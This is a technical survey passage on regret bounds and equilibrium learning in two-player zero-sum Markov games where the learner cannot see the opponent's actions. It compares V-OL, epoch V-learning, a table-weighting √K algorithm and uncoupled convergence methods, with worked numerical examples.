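The value V_h(s) affects the learner's choices only at the previous step, where it forms part of y and so influences whether the learner picks actions that lead towards s. It does not affect what the learner does in s itself. V-OL never solves a matrix game, and it stores about HSA numbers, where S is the largest number of states at any one step. Its tables stay the same size when opponents are added, whereas each added opponent multiplies the number of columns in a Q table.

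### Why the opponent's actions do not enter the bound

As in Q-OL, the estimates have to stay above the minimax value V*. The proof again works backwards from the last step. Suppose the estimates at step h + 1 are never too low, and consider t visits to a state s at step h. The opponent may have used a different policy on each visit. If the learner had used its Nash mix on all of these visits, its expected reward plus future value would have been at least V*_h(s) each time. The best single mix in hindsight would have done at least as well.

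V-OL is not given that mix, but its bandit algorithm ensures that the learner's weighted average of y falls short of the best mix's average by at most order √(GH³A/t). The bonus covers this shortfall, so V_h(s) is at least V*_h(s) with high probability.

In Q-OL the bonus has to cover only the randomness of the next state. In V-OL it must also cover what the learner loses by not knowing which action is best. This increases the bonus by a factor of √A, but t now counts visits to a state instead of visits to one of its AB entries. The dependence on B, the number of opponent actions, disappears because a bandit bound depends on how many actions the learner has, however their losses are generated. An informed learner can also avoid this dependence by ignoring b and running V-OL.

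### Where the exponent 2/3 comes from

Let δ_h be the amount by which the estimate V_h exceeds what the learner will really earn, on average, from step h to the end of the episode. Since V₁ is at least the minimax value, regret is at most the sum of δ₁ over all episodes. Each sample y stays in the average on later visits, with a total weight of 1 + 1/(GH). Summing over the K episodes gives, up to noise,

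Σδ_h ≤ (1 + 1/(GH)) Σδ_{h+1} + (1/(GH)) Σ(real reward from step h on) + bonuses.

The middle term is the damage done by old samples. The real reward is at most H, so this term adds at most K/G at each step, or order HK/G over an episode's H steps. The bonuses add up to order √(GH⁵SAK). With G = 1, the choice made for self-play, the middle term is as large as the total reward and the bound is useless. A larger G shrinks this term but leaves fewer useful samples in each average, so the bonuses grow. For K = 10⁶, ignoring every factor except G and K:

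| G | Bonuses, √(GK) | Old samples, K/G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 3,162 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 31,623 | 1,000 |

Both columns equal K^(2/3) when G = K^(1/3). With the other factors included, Tian and colleagues choose G = (K/(SA))^(1/3)/H and obtain regret of Õ(H²(SA)^(1/3)K^(2/3) + H²S).

The leading term falls below HK, the largest possible regret, only when K exceeds H³SA. With H = 10, ten states per step and five actions, this threshold is 50,000 episodes. Guaranteeing an average regret of at most one point per episode, out of a possible ten, takes 5 × 10⁷ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

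The proof bounds the sum of δ₁, so the learner earns nearly as much as its own estimates predict. This is a stronger result than a bound on regret alone. Tian and colleagues point out that when a weak opponent keeps those estimates above the minimax value, V-OL earns correspondingly more than its regret bound guarantees. The learner can also compute the difference between estimate and reward as it plays, without knowing the minimax value or anything about its opponent.

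### Learning in epochs

If the opponent never changes its policy, the learner faces an ordinary Markov decision process, where √K external regret is standard. V-OL's guarantee is still K^(2/3) in that case, and Tian and colleagues left open whether V-learning could do better. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues answered this question in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, using a simpler form of V-learning that Mao and colleagues had designed in 2022 for self-play.

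Epoch V-learning divides the visits to each state into epochs that grow by a factor of 1 + η. With η = 0.1, the epochs last 2, 3, 4, …, 11 visits, then 13, 15, 17, 19, 21, 24. The value V_h(s) stays fixed during an epoch. When the epoch ends, the learner sets it to the average of only that epoch's samples y plus a bonus, capped at H − h + 1, and restarts the state's bandit algorithm from a uniform mix. At η = 0.1, a million visits make about 100 epochs, and late in the run an epoch contains about 9% of all visits so far.

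The parameter η has the same role as 1/(GH) in V-OL. A small η means short epochs, so the values are recent, but the bandit algorithm restarts more often. These restarts make the bonuses of order √(K/η).

The cost of outdated values is easier to follow than in V-OL. Let N_τ be the number of visits in epoch τ and E_τ the value that the learner computes at its end. During epoch τ the learner relies on E_{τ−1}, although what it collects averages to about E_τ. The total overestimate at this state is therefore

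Σ_τ N_τ (E_{τ−1} − E_τ).

Each E_τ appears in this sum twice, with weights +N_{τ+1} and −N_τ. These weights nearly cancel, leaving η times the total amount by which the estimates exceed the true benchmark.

Tian and colleagues in effect assume that this excess could always be as large as H. Liu and colleagues use the empirical Nash value as the benchmark, and notice that the excess can be large only if the opponent often plays something milder than the most damaging mixture of its own recorded policies. Call that mixture ν*. They define

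C = Σ_h Σ_k TV(ν_h^k(s_h^k), ν*_h(s_h^k)),

where s_h^k is the state that play reaches at step h of episode k. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. C is 0 if the opponent never changes, and it cannot exceed HK. Moving the opponent's mix by a distance x changes the learner's expected reward by at most 2Hx, so C limits the excess. For an opponent that fixes its sequence of policies in advance, the regret is of order

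ηH³C + H√(H²A·SK/η),

up to logarithms, for any η between S/K and 1/H. Here, and in the rest of Liu and colleagues' results, S counts the states at all steps together.

With C = 0 and η = 1/H, this gives external regret of Õ(√(H⁵SAK)) against a fixed opponent, the first √K bound for V-learning in an ordinary Markov decision process. If C is larger but known, the best η gives regret that scales with C and K as √K + (CK)^(1/3).

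### Restarting when the opponent changes

C can be large even when the opponent rarely changes its play. In the rock, paper, scissors example where the opponent plays Rock 500 times and then Paper 500 times, its most damaging mixture is Rock with probability 1/3 and Paper with probability 2/3. Pure Rock is at distance 2/3 from this mixture and pure Paper is at distance 1/3, so C is 500 × 2/3 + 500 × 1/3 = 500. Liu and colleagues therefore also use L, which is one plus the number of times the opponent switches policy. In the example, L is 2, and √(LK) is about 45, while √K + (CK)^(1/3) is about 111.

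For other opponents, C is the better measure. Suppose an opponent changes its mix slightly in every one of a million one-step episodes but never moves further than 0.001 from ν*. Then L is a million, so √(LK) is no better than K. But C is at most 1,000, so (CK)^(1/3) is at most 1,000, which equals √K.

The learner knows neither C nor L in advance. Liu and colleagues' main algorithm finds a suitable η by running epoch V-learning repeatedly and tracking the difference between the predicted reward V₁(s₁) and the reward collected. While η = 1/H and the opponent keeps the same policy, this difference stays, with high probability, below a threshold that the learner can calculate. If the difference crosses the threshold, the opponent must have switched policies, and the learner restarts.

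After four such restarts the learner tries a smaller parameter, η = 1/(4H), with a higher threshold. If the difference crosses that threshold too, the learner allows itself 16 runs with η = 1/H and then one with η = 1/(16H), and so on, multiplying by four each time. The 16 runs at 1/H together can cost about as much as the single run at 1/(16H), so neither kind of run dominates the total. The resulting bound is

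Õ(min{√K + (CK)^(1/3), √(LK)}),

leaving out the factors of H, S and A. Since C is at most HK, the regret never grows faster than K^(2/3).

Liu and colleagues point out that an earlier restart method by Wei and Luo (2021) achieves the same √(LK) rate for a single agent in a changing environment, even when the comparison is with the best policy for each separate episode. With that stronger comparison, the guarantee becomes linear in K if the environment changes all the time. The bound in terms of C helps in that case.

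An adaptive opponent makes regret against the empirical benchmark harder to bound. The empirical Nash value depends on every policy the opponent will use, including later ones that may depend on random outcomes in the current episode, so the usual bounds on random noise do not apply. Liu and colleagues therefore prove their noise bounds for a fine grid of possible value functions at once, which multiplies the √K term by S^(1/4). For ordinary Nash-value regret, whose benchmark depends only on the game, the bound is the same against an adaptive opponent as against a fixed sequence of policies.

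### Why one forgetting rate is not enough

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues' *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* showed that epoch V-learning with a fixed η cannot guarantee regret below order K^(2/3). Their explanation starts with a plain running average. One example is a two-step game with K = 10⁶ episodes in which the learner always reaches the same state at the second step and has only one action there. The state gives a reward of 1 in the first 990,000 episodes and nothing in the last 10,000. Each missed reward counts as one unit of loss.

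The learner loses 10,000 units over the final 10,000 episodes. It updates the first step using the average loss at the state, which reaches only 1% by the last episode. Over those 10,000 episodes, the running average therefore passes at most 100 units of loss back to the first step (the actual total is about 50). If the learner had an alternative at the first step, it would have almost no reason to take it.

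An average over the most recent W visits would react within about W episodes, but its random error would stay at about 1/√W, adding up to a total loss of about K/√W. With W = 100,000, the lag adds a loss of up to 100,000 and the random error about 3,000. With W = 1,000, the lag adds up to 1,000 and the random error about 32,000. The sum is of order K^(2/3) at best, near W = 10,000. This is the same trade-off as in V-OL, with W in place of K/G.

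The formal proof turns each cost into a game that epoch V-learning plays badly.

The case of long epochs, where η exceeds K^(−1/3), uses a game in which the learner has three actions at the first step. One leads to a risky state and two lead to a safe state, and both states give a reward of 1 at first. The learner cannot distinguish the two states by their rewards, so for at least one labelling of the actions it takes the risky one at least a third of the time on average. At some point the opponent cuts the reward in the risky state to 0. The learner's value for that state does not change until the current epoch there ends, and each visit until then loses one point of reward. Averaged over all possible times for the switch, the total loss is at least ηK/90, which is more than K^(2/3)/90.

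If η is at most K^(−1/3), no epoch lasts longer than 4K^(2/3) visits. The opponent never changes, and one of the learner's three actions is worse than the others by 1/(48K^(1/3)). For K = 10⁶ this gap is 1/4,800, and detecting it takes roughly 4,800² visits, or 23 million, but an epoch has at most 40,000. The learner therefore restarts long before it could find the bad action. For at least one choice of the bad action, the learner plays it at least a quarter of the time, so the regret is at least K^(2/3)/192.

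The argument limits what can be learned from the data in one epoch, so a better bandit algorithm would not help. But the constants are so small that K^(2/3)/192 is only 52 points when K is a million, and it exceeds √K only after about 5 × 10¹³ episodes. The theorem determines the rate for a fixed η but matters little for runs of ordinary length.

The proof also rules out less for V-learning than it may seem to. The opponents in both games switch policy at most once, so L is at most 2, and the February algorithm with restarts guarantees order √K against them. Liu and colleagues take the proof as a sign of an intrinsic difficulty with methods that learn each step separately, but it does not settle whether an opponent that switches often can force the February algorithm to K^(2/3).

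### Weighing fixed predictions

Liu and colleagues' new algorithm reaches Õ(H^(3/2)S√(AK)) empirical Nash-value regret with high probability against any opponent that commits to a policy for each episode, even one that adapts to all earlier play. The algorithm starts with a huge collection of fixed tables, each containing a guess at the future reward from every state, and changes only how much weight it gives to each table. It avoids the lag because it never averages values.

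The paper works with losses between 0 and 1. In terms of rewards, a table U assigns to every state s at steps 2 to H a prediction U_h(s) between 0 and H − h + 1, in multiples of 1/K. Every table predicts the maximum, H, at the first step and 0 after the last. For each table and state, the learner also keeps a mix of actions that would suit it if the table were right. An episode then works like this:

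1. Start from the global weights w(U), which add up to 1 over all tables.
2. Choose local weights q(U|s) for every state. At the first step they equal the global weights.
3. In state s, play the average of the tables' mixes under the local weights. This amounts to drawing a table afresh in every state and using its mix there.
4. After the episode, compute feedback for every table at each visited state, and use it to update the global weights and the mixes.

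The feedback comes from the Bellman residual

U_h(s) − [r + U_{h+1}(s′)],

which compares a table's prediction with the reward received plus the same table's prediction for the next state. If the residual is positive, the table predicted too much, and its weight falls. The learner sees the result of only one action, so it estimates the results of the others by importance weighting, as V-OL does. The update is a form of exponential weights called online mirror descent, which adjusts the tables' weights and their mixes together.

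Over an episode, a table's residuals sum to its prediction at the first state minus the total reward the learner earned. Suppose H = 3, the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 1, and a table predicts 3, 1.8 and 1 at the three states. Its residuals are 0.2, 0.3 and 0, which sum to 0.5. This equals the first prediction, which is the maximum of 3, minus the 2.5 that the learner earned. The predictions for the second and third states cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. Predicting too much therefore cannot reduce the sum, since a higher prediction that lowers the residual at one step raises the residual at the next step by the same amount.

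One table in the collection holds the empirical Nash values, up to rounding. If the learner uses the matching mix, then at every step after the first, the reward plus the next prediction is on average at least the current prediction, whichever of its recorded policies the opponent uses. The values are rounded in the direction that preserves this inequality. The table's average feedback is therefore never bad after the first step, and exponential weights guarantee that the learner's total feedback is not much worse than the table's.

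In the example with 990,000 good episodes, a table that predicts a reward of 1 in the second-step state has a residual of 1 there from the first bad episode on, and the earlier good episodes do not reduce it.

#### The drift term

The learner draws a table at each step of an episode, so the predictions in its feedback need not cancel. Suppose the table it draws at step 4 predicts 9 for the next state, but the tables it draws from in that state predict 6 on average. The residual at step 4 includes a future reward of 9, while the residual at step 5 starts from 6. No residual includes the 3-point difference, so the feedback makes the episode look 3 points better than it was. Liu and colleagues call the total of these discrepancies drift. It corresponds to the lag in V-learning, where the update at the first step also uses a value that later play does not achieve.

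The learner could prevent positive drift by always following the table with the highest prediction for the current state, but that table may have a tiny global weight. To make the global update reflect what the learner actually played, the algorithm multiplies each table's feedback by q(U|s)/w(U), the ratio of the table's local weight to its global weight. If a table holds all of the local weight but only 0.1% of the global weight, this factor is 1,000, which would amplify the noise enough to swamp the update.

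The local weights have to balance drift against noise. If the learner follows only a pool of tables with total global weight m, in proportion to their global weights, noise lowers the value by about c/m, where c is a small constant. Suppose c = 0.02, and tables with 1% of the global weight predict 9 for some state while the rest predict 5. Following the 1% is worth 9 − 0.02/0.01 = 7, which is better than following all the tables, worth 5.04 − 0.02 = 5.02. The tables in the small pool predict 2 points more than the 7 that the learner can count on, but they hold only 1% of the weight, so the average discrepancy is 0.02, which equals c.

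This works for any set of predictions. If x is the value of the best pool, then every pool with average prediction u and weight m satisfies x ≥ u − c/m, so m(u − x) ≤ c. Each state therefore adds at most c to the combined loss from drift and noise, and all S states add at most Sc.

The drift also depends on the next states, which the opponent influences in ways the learner cannot observe. An action the opponent has never used could lead to any state. Before each episode, the learner therefore chooses the local weights that minimise drift plus noise under the worst possible transition rules. It can compute these weights by working backwards from the last step. The argument about pools shows that the minimum is at most 2(A+1)Sλ, in units of the maximum episode reward H, where λ is the learning rate.

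Exponential weights add a cost that grows with the logarithm of the number of tables, which is at most S log(HK+1). In the same units, the total regret is of order

HS log(HK)/λ + ASλK.

The best λ makes both terms about S√(HAK), up to logarithms, and multiplying by H gives H^(3/2)S√(AK). The bound holds for all tables simultaneously, so it still applies when an adaptive opponent's later behaviour determines which table is the right one. This removes the difficulty that gave the February algorithm's bound an extra factor in S.

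### What the √K guarantee costs

The regret depends only on the logarithm of the number of tables, but the algorithm has to store and update every table, and there can be up to (HK+1)^S of them. When K is a million, even the two-step game with one safe and one risky state has about 10¹² tables, since each of the two predictions can take about a million values. With ten states, H = 5 and the same K, the limit is about 10⁶⁷. Liu and colleagues put the memory at order SA times the number of tables, and the total running time at about S²K times the 3.5th power of that number. The algorithm can therefore run only on toy problems, and the paper leaves open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can reach the same rate.

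| Algorithm | Benchmark | Regret's growth with K | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-OL | Minimax value | K^(2/3) | Light |
| Epoch V-learning with restarts | Empirical Nash value | min{√K + (CK)^(1/3), √(LK)} | Light |
| Candidate tables | Empirical Nash value | √K | Exponential in S |

The bound for candidate tables has the best possible dependence on K and A, up to logarithms, because even ordinary Markov decision processes require regret of order H√(SAK). The new bound is larger by a factor of √(HS), or about 32 when H = 10 and there are 100 states in total. It is unknown whether hidden actions make this factor necessary or whether a better proof or algorithm could remove it.

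With S′ states at each step, the new bound is H^(5/2)S′√(AK), and V-OL's is H²(S′A)^(1/3)K^(2/3). The new bound grows more slowly with K, but ignoring constants and logarithms, V-OL's is smaller until K reaches H³S′⁴A. For H = 10, ten states per step and five actions, that is 50 million episodes. The new algorithm's main value is in proving that a √K rate is achievable when the opponent's actions are hidden. Appel and Kosoy's earlier √K bound did not prove this for simultaneous moves because it uses a lower benchmark.

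Liu and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 materially influenced parts of both the lower bound and the algorithm, and that they checked the mathematics themselves.

### Endless games

All of these guarantees are for episodic games. DONQ-learning, UCSG and PSRL-ZSG handle average reward against an arbitrary opponent, but they need to observe the opponent's actions. In their survey of related work, Cravic and colleagues list V-learning only under finite-horizon games. For discounted games with hidden actions, they cite gradient methods, which are designed to find an equilibrium and do not bound regret against an arbitrary opponent. The closest method for average reward is the single-agent algorithm that runs a bandit in every state, but it assumes that every policy keeps visiting every state.

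The negative results carry over more easily, because an episodic game that restarts every H steps is an endless game. Cravic and colleagues give this as their reason for not trying to achieve low external regret.

V-OL itself can probably be extended, at a slower rate. Suppose a learner runs its update with DONQ-learning's artificial discount, replacing H by the effective horizon M and using one table for all steps. The proof that the estimates stay above the true values still works if it proceeds forwards in time instead of backwards through an episode. In a game with diameter D, the regret then has three main parts:

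- DT/M, because the discounted objective only approximates the average reward.
- T/G, because each sample has a total weight of 1 + 1/(GM) and can be as large as M.
- Order M√(GM·SAT), from the bonuses.

With M and G both of order T^(1/6), each part is of order T^(5/6). Neither Tian and colleagues nor Cravic and colleagues state this bound. It is much weaker than DONQ-learning's T^(2/3), partly because the learner's samples now vary with the opponent's hidden actions. In DONQ-learning, only the next state is random once both actions are known, so the bonus can be based on D, but here it has to allow for the whole range M.

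Neither the bounds in terms of C and L nor the √K algorithm has a known counterpart for average reward. Both rely on the opponent keeping one policy for a whole episode, but in an endless game the opponent may change its policy at every step. The candidate tables also rely on each episode having a last step, which an endless game lacks. A table's residuals add up to the learner's loss because every table predicts 0 after the last step, and the learner finds its local weights by planning backwards from that step.

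## Whether low regret means the equilibrium has been learned

Low Nash-value regret shows that a learner collected about as much reward as the minimax value, or more. It is tempting to conclude that the learner has solved the game. But success in a zero-sum game can mean four different things:

- Earning the value: the learner's average reward is at least the minimax value, apart from an error that vanishes over time. Nash-value regret measures this.
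- Estimating the value: the learner's V(s) is close to the true V*(s).
- Holding a Nash policy: the policy that the learner would now commit to guarantees close to V* against every opponent, including opponents it has never met.
- Reaching equilibrium together: two learners play each other, and the duality gap of their current policies shrinks to zero.

A learner that holds a Nash policy also earns the value, but it may not know the value. In the game with states X and Y, one round of Shapley's iteration finds the right policy while the value estimate is still far off. A learner can also know the value without knowing a Nash policy. Anyone who knows that a game is symmetric, like rock, paper, scissors, knows its value but may not know a Nash policy for it. And a learner can earn the value without achieving any of the other three.

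### DONQ-learning against an opponent that always plays Rock

Take rock, paper, scissors with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The learner uses DONQ-learning, which plays the best mix for a table of optimistic estimates, with M = 100 and so γ = 0.99. The minimax value is half a point per round, or M/2 = 50 in discounted terms. Let D = 1 be the learner's upper bound on the diameter, and let log(2T/δ) be 20. The bonus after τ visits to an entry is then

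β_τ = 2√(100 × 20/τ) = √(8,000/τ).

All nine entries start at 100, and the opponent always plays Rock. Each time the learner plays Paper, the new sample is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, plus the bonus, so the entry for Paper against Rock never falls. The other two entries in the Rock column eventually fall, because their samples are 99.5 for Rock and 99 for Scissors, each plus the bonus. The columns for the opponent's Paper and Scissors stay at 100, since the opponent never plays them. If the learner breaks ties evenly, it stops playing Scissors after about 24,000 rounds and Rock after about 73,000, and from then on it always plays Paper.

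| Achievement | State of the learner that has settled on Paper |
|---|---|
| Earning the value | It earns 1 per round, twice the minimax value |
| Estimating the value | Its estimate is 100 and the true value is 50 |
| Holding a Nash policy | Paper guarantees 0, because Scissors beats it every time |
| Reaching equilibrium together | The duality gap is 100, the largest possible |

More rounds against the same opponent would not correct the estimate or the policy. The row for Paper has 100 in every column, so the value of the matrix stays at 100.

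Suppose the opponent switches to Scissors. The learner keeps playing Paper and loses every round, and each sample for Paper against Scissors is 99 plus the bonus. The entry falls below 100 only when its average bonus is below 1. With Cravic and colleagues' learning rate, that average lies between β_τ and 2β_τ, so the drop takes at least 8,000 losing visits and at most about 32,000. The actual figure is about 8,080, because the learning rate puts most of the weight on the last few hundred visits. The learner then plays mostly Rock, which beats Scissors. The learner's value estimate still hardly moves, because Rock's row is also close to 100 in every column.

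#### How this fits the regret bound

Over a losing streak of 8,080 rounds, the learner loses about 4,040 points relative to the minimax value. Before the switch, it gained half a point per round over that value, so if it had already played Paper against Rock for 8,080 rounds, it is no worse off overall.

The loss from the streak is also small compared with the regret that the bound allows. With the setting that Cravic and colleagues recommend for expected regret, M = 100 corresponds to a run of about 360 million steps. The logarithm is then about 40 instead of 20, which doubles the streak to about 16,000 rounds and the loss to about 8,000 points. The leading terms of the bound allow a regret of about 47 million points, or 13% of the run. The streak grows in proportion to M log T, and M grows only as T^(1/3), so the streak takes up a smaller share of longer runs.

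Cravic and colleagues describe the aim of this kind of regret as a defensive strategy that works against the opponent at hand. Playing Paper against an opponent who plays Rock meets that aim. The bound limits how much the learner can lose while it finds out that something has changed, but not how exploitable it is in the meantime.

Learning the value accurately would take far longer. Suppose the opponent and the learner both play all three moves equally often, so every entry receives data. If every entry has an average bonus of b, their common value settles at 50 + 100b. The learner needs b = 0.01 to be within one point of the true value of 50, and reaching that takes 80 million visits to each of the nine entries, or 720 million rounds. Throughout those rounds the learner earns the minimax value on average, because every action earns an average of half a point against an opponent who plays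 all three moves equally often.

#### Tiny regret with unknown columns

Even a much stronger regret guarantee does not imply that the equilibrium has been learned. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) studies matrix games in which the learner sees the opponent's actions. For every fixed payoff matrix, its algorithm keeps Nash-value regret below c(log T)² against any opponent, where the constant c depends on the matrix. Earlier work had achieved this rate only for two-by-two games, or for learners that see a noisy copy of the whole matrix each round.

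The algorithm relies on the fact that, at a Nash policy, every column the opponent could reasonably use gives the learner the same payoff. Estimation errors upset this balance, so after each of the opponent's actions the learner adjusts its mix slightly to earn more against the column it has just seen. If the opponent keeps choosing the same column, these adjustments earn the learner a surplus that offsets its estimation errors, while an opponent that spreads its play across columns gives the learner the data it needs.

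Entries with too few observations keep the highest possible payoff as their estimate. If the opponent never plays a column, the learner never finds out what is in it, yet the learner's regret is still tiny. Zhang also notes that the rate depends on seeing the opponent's actions. When they are hidden, regret must be of order √T in the worst case, even if the learner knows that the game belongs to a small fixed family of two-by-two games. This qualifies the comparison between UCB and Exp3 for matrix games, where the learner with less information had the better bound, because seeing the opponent's actions is a large advantage in a fixed game over a long enough run.

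### An opponent that looks for weaknesses

The always-Rock learner kept a bad policy because its opponent never exploited it. A designer who controls both players can make the opponent do so. Wei and colleagues call this the offline setting, and they adapt UCSG to it by changing only how the opponent plays. At the start of each phase, the learner still picks the most favourable game that fits the data and an optimal policy μ for that game. The opponent then picks, from the same set of games, the one in which μ does worst, and plays a best reply to μ in that game.

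This produces two numbers in every phase. Let U be what μ guarantees in the favourable game, and let W be what μ earns against the opponent's reply in the unfavourable one. If the true game fits the data, which happens with high probability, J* is at most about U, and μ guarantees at least about W in the true game. With t the step at which the phase began, the planner's rounding error is at most 1/√t on each side, so

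J* − (what μ guarantees) ≤ U − W + 2/√t.

The designer can compute every term on the right-hand side. At the end of the run, the designer takes the policy from the phase where that side is smallest, and that minimum is a proven upper bound on how exploitable the policy is. A policy that guarantees at least J* − ε is an ε-maximin policy.

To bound the number of steps, let N be the number the players spend in phases where the policy is exploitable by more than ε. The total exploitability over those steps is at least εN. But the opponent's policy leads play to the states and actions where the two games differ, so uncertainty there shrinks, and the total is at most of order DS√(ABN). Together, these bounds imply that N is at most of order D²S²AB/ε². This argument assumes that every pair of stationary policies reaches every state within D steps on average, and the full bound has an additional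 term D³S⁵AB.

Wei and colleagues also prove a bound of order DS²AB/ε³ under a weaker assumption, that each player can reach any state within D steps on average whatever stationary policy the other uses. For the small game with five states, three actions per player and D = 5, this bound is about a million steps for ε = 0.1 and a billion for ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound under the stronger assumption is about 4 million and 60 million steps, respectively.

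Controlling the opponent may also help with traps. Wei and colleagues suggest that offline learning could succeed in a game where the two players must cooperate to reach every state, although no learner can keep its regret low there against a hostile opponent. In the game with the cell, for example, the designer can have the opponent open the door.

A learner facing a real opponent has none of this. The opponent has no reason to expose a weakness in the learner early, because it gains more by waiting until the learner is committed.

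### Why averaging policies state by state fails

Self-play algorithms that run two regret-minimising learners need some way to turn a record of play into a policy. In a matrix game G, the average of past mixes works. Let x̄ and ȳ be the two players' average mixes over T rounds. Payoffs are linear in each player's mix, so the duality gap of the averages is

max over x of xᵀGȳ − min over y of x̄ᵀGy = (sum of the two external regrets)/T.

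The rewards the players received appear in both regrets with opposite signs, so they cancel when the regrets are added. If both regrets grow as √T, the players' average strategies are within order 1/√T of equilibrium.

The obvious extension to Markov games, averaging the mixes separately in every state, can produce a policy that does worse than the policies it averages. In one example, the learner first enters a left or right room, and in each room one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. In odd episodes, the learner's policy enters the left room and acts correctly there, but would choose the wrong action in the right room. In even episodes, it does the reverse. The learner gets a reward of 1 in every episode, but the state-by-state average picks both the room and the action uniformly at random, so its expected reward is only 1/2.

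A policy's expected reward depends on products of its probabilities at different steps, so averaging those probabilities doesn't average the rewards. Bai and colleagues note that for this reason the minimax theorem for Markov games is not simply the theorem for matrix games. Averaging in each room over only the episodes that visited it would fix the example, but it doesn't work in general because a new opponent can change how often each old policy reaches a state.

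A learner avoids the problem and earns 1 if it draws one of the two policies before the episode and follows it throughout. The certified policies of Bai and colleagues are a more elaborate version of this, which redraws a past episode at every step.

However, the resulting policy is hard to describe because its mix of actions in a given state depends on its earlier random draws, so it no longer assigns one mix to each state and step. The version for V-learning looks up only the states, so a player can follow it without seeing the opponent's actions.

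The certificate comes from the second, pessimistic table. If the always-Rock learner had kept such a table, starting at 0, the entry for Paper against Scissors would have stayed at 0, showing that the learner had no evidence that Paper guaranteed anything.

### Two independent learners

Training produces certified policies at the end, but the mixes the players use during training may never settle. Learners that minimise regret often cycle. In rock, paper, scissors, one player drifts towards Rock, the other responds with more Paper, the first moves on to Scissors, and so on. Their average play approaches the even mix, while their current play may stay far from it.

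Researchers have therefore looked for algorithms whose current policies converge even when the learners are uncoupled, meaning that each player runs its own copy and sees only the states, its own actions and its own rewards. One practical motive is that averaging is awkward for large systems. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Harder Path* that it is unclear how to average policies represented by neural networks.

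#### Slow values and fast policies

In 2021, Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, gave a simple uncoupled method for discounted games. Each player keeps an estimate q(s,a) of what each of its own actions is worth against the opponent's present play, and a value v(s) for every state. On its cth visit to state s, the player does the following:

1. It chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(q(s,a)/κ), where the temperature κ controls how random its play is.
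2. It moves q(s,a) towards r + γv(s′), with a step size of α_c divided by the probability of a. The division makes up for the fact that it tries some actions rarely.
3. It moves v(s) towards the average of q(s,·) under its current mix, with a smaller step size β_c.

Since v changes slowly, the players face a nearly fixed matrix game at each state for long stretches, and this kind of learning converges in a fixed zero-sum matrix game. The values then move slowly towards the fixed point of Shapley's iteration.

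Sayin and colleagues prove that the value estimates converge to V* with probability 1. The players' policies also converge when averaged state by state with suitable weights. This is consistent with the two-room example because the future values here stop changing, so every state eventually becomes a single matrix game, where averaging is sound.

Exact convergence requires every infinite sequence of actions to have a positive chance of reaching any state within a fixed number of steps. If only some sequences of actions lead from each state to every other, the players must keep the temperature above zero, which leaves an error proportional to the temperature. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2023) point out in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* that the policies in use may still cycle.

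The theorem gives no convergence rate, and the schedules suggest that convergence can be very slow. Sayin and colleagues use α_c = 1/c^0.9 and β_c = 1/c in their experiments, so a state needs 10¹⁰ visits before its value estimates move ten times more slowly than its action estimates. In one of their two test cases, the temperature starts at 0.07 and should tend to zero, but the formula still gives about 0.065 after 100 million visits to a state. The value estimates nonetheless approach the equilibrium values in the experiments, though the games have only five states, three actions per player, and an effective horizon of 2.5 steps (γ = 0.6).

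#### Convergence of current play

Cai and colleagues were the first to prove a convergence rate for current policies in matrix games where players see only their own rewards. Their method is a form of Exp3 with an added pull towards uniform play. Two such learners would circle the equilibrium without the pull, which makes them spiral in towards the equilibrium of a slightly altered game. The pull weakens over time, so the altered game approaches the original. After t rounds, the duality gap is of order t^(−1/8) with high probability.

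For discounted Markov games, this method runs in every state while the values are updated slowly. If every pair of stationary policies reaches every state within L steps on average, the duality gap shrinks as t^(−1/(9+ν)) for any chosen ν > 0. A smaller ν gives a faster rate but increases the factor (LM)^(2+1/ν) in the bound. With ν = 1, the rate is t^(−1/10) and the factor is (LM)³. Reducing ν to 0.1 improves the rate only slightly, to t^(−1/9.1), and raises the factor to (LM)¹².

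Without any assumption on the transitions, they prove a weaker result that they call path convergence. It looks only at the states that play visits, and asks how much the players could gain by changing their mixes in that state alone, if both played optimally afterwards. The number of steps at which this gain exceeds u is at most of order

S²A³M¹⁶/u⁹,

times the twentieth power of a logarithm. At γ = 0.9, the factor M¹⁶ is 10¹⁶. With five states, three actions and u = 1, which is a tenth of the largest possible value, the formula gives about 7 × 10¹⁸ steps before the logarithm. Path convergence does imply that both players earn the minimax value in the long run. It does not produce a policy that is safe in states the players rarely visit, and an opponent could steer play there later.

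In October 2026, Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, improved the rate to t^(−1/4) under the same assumption about L. With high probability, the duality gap of the current policies is at most of order

(A+B)(L+1)^(1/4) M^(9/4)/t^(1/4)

at every step t, up to logarithms, and the players need to know neither L nor the length of the run.

In the earlier method, a single value estimate both averages noisy samples and defines the matrix game used to update the policy. Fast averaging keeps changing that game before the policy can solve it, but slower averaging delays all of the learning. Zhang's algorithm instead uses a fast moving average to track the samples and a separate value to define the matrix game. This second value moves towards the average in small, capped steps, and only after play has visited every state since the last change.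 The algorithm also reduces its pull towards mixed play more slowly while the values lag behind.

The improvement matters most for reaching a small duality gap. Halving the gap takes about 16 times as many steps at the new rate of t^(−1/4), and more than 500 times as many at the old rate. Even at the new rate, with three actions per player, L = 10 and γ = 0.9, the bound on the gap falls to 1, out of a possible 10, only after about 10¹³ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

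The assumption about L is demanding, and even the game with states X and Y violates it. *Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2026) assumes only that under at least one policy, play reaches every state and settles into its long-run pattern in bounded time. Mixing evenly between actions does this in the game with X and Y. The paper's algorithm smooths each player's best response with a different measure of randomness, the Tsallis entropy, so that players explore enough without relying on the rules of the game. It finds an approximate Nash equilibrium in polynomial time.

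| Uncoupled method | What the game must satisfy | What converges | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sayin and colleagues | Any actions can lead to every state | Values and averaged policies | None proved |
| Cai and colleagues, irreducible games | Every policy pair reaches every state within L steps | Current policies | t^(−1/(9+ν)) |
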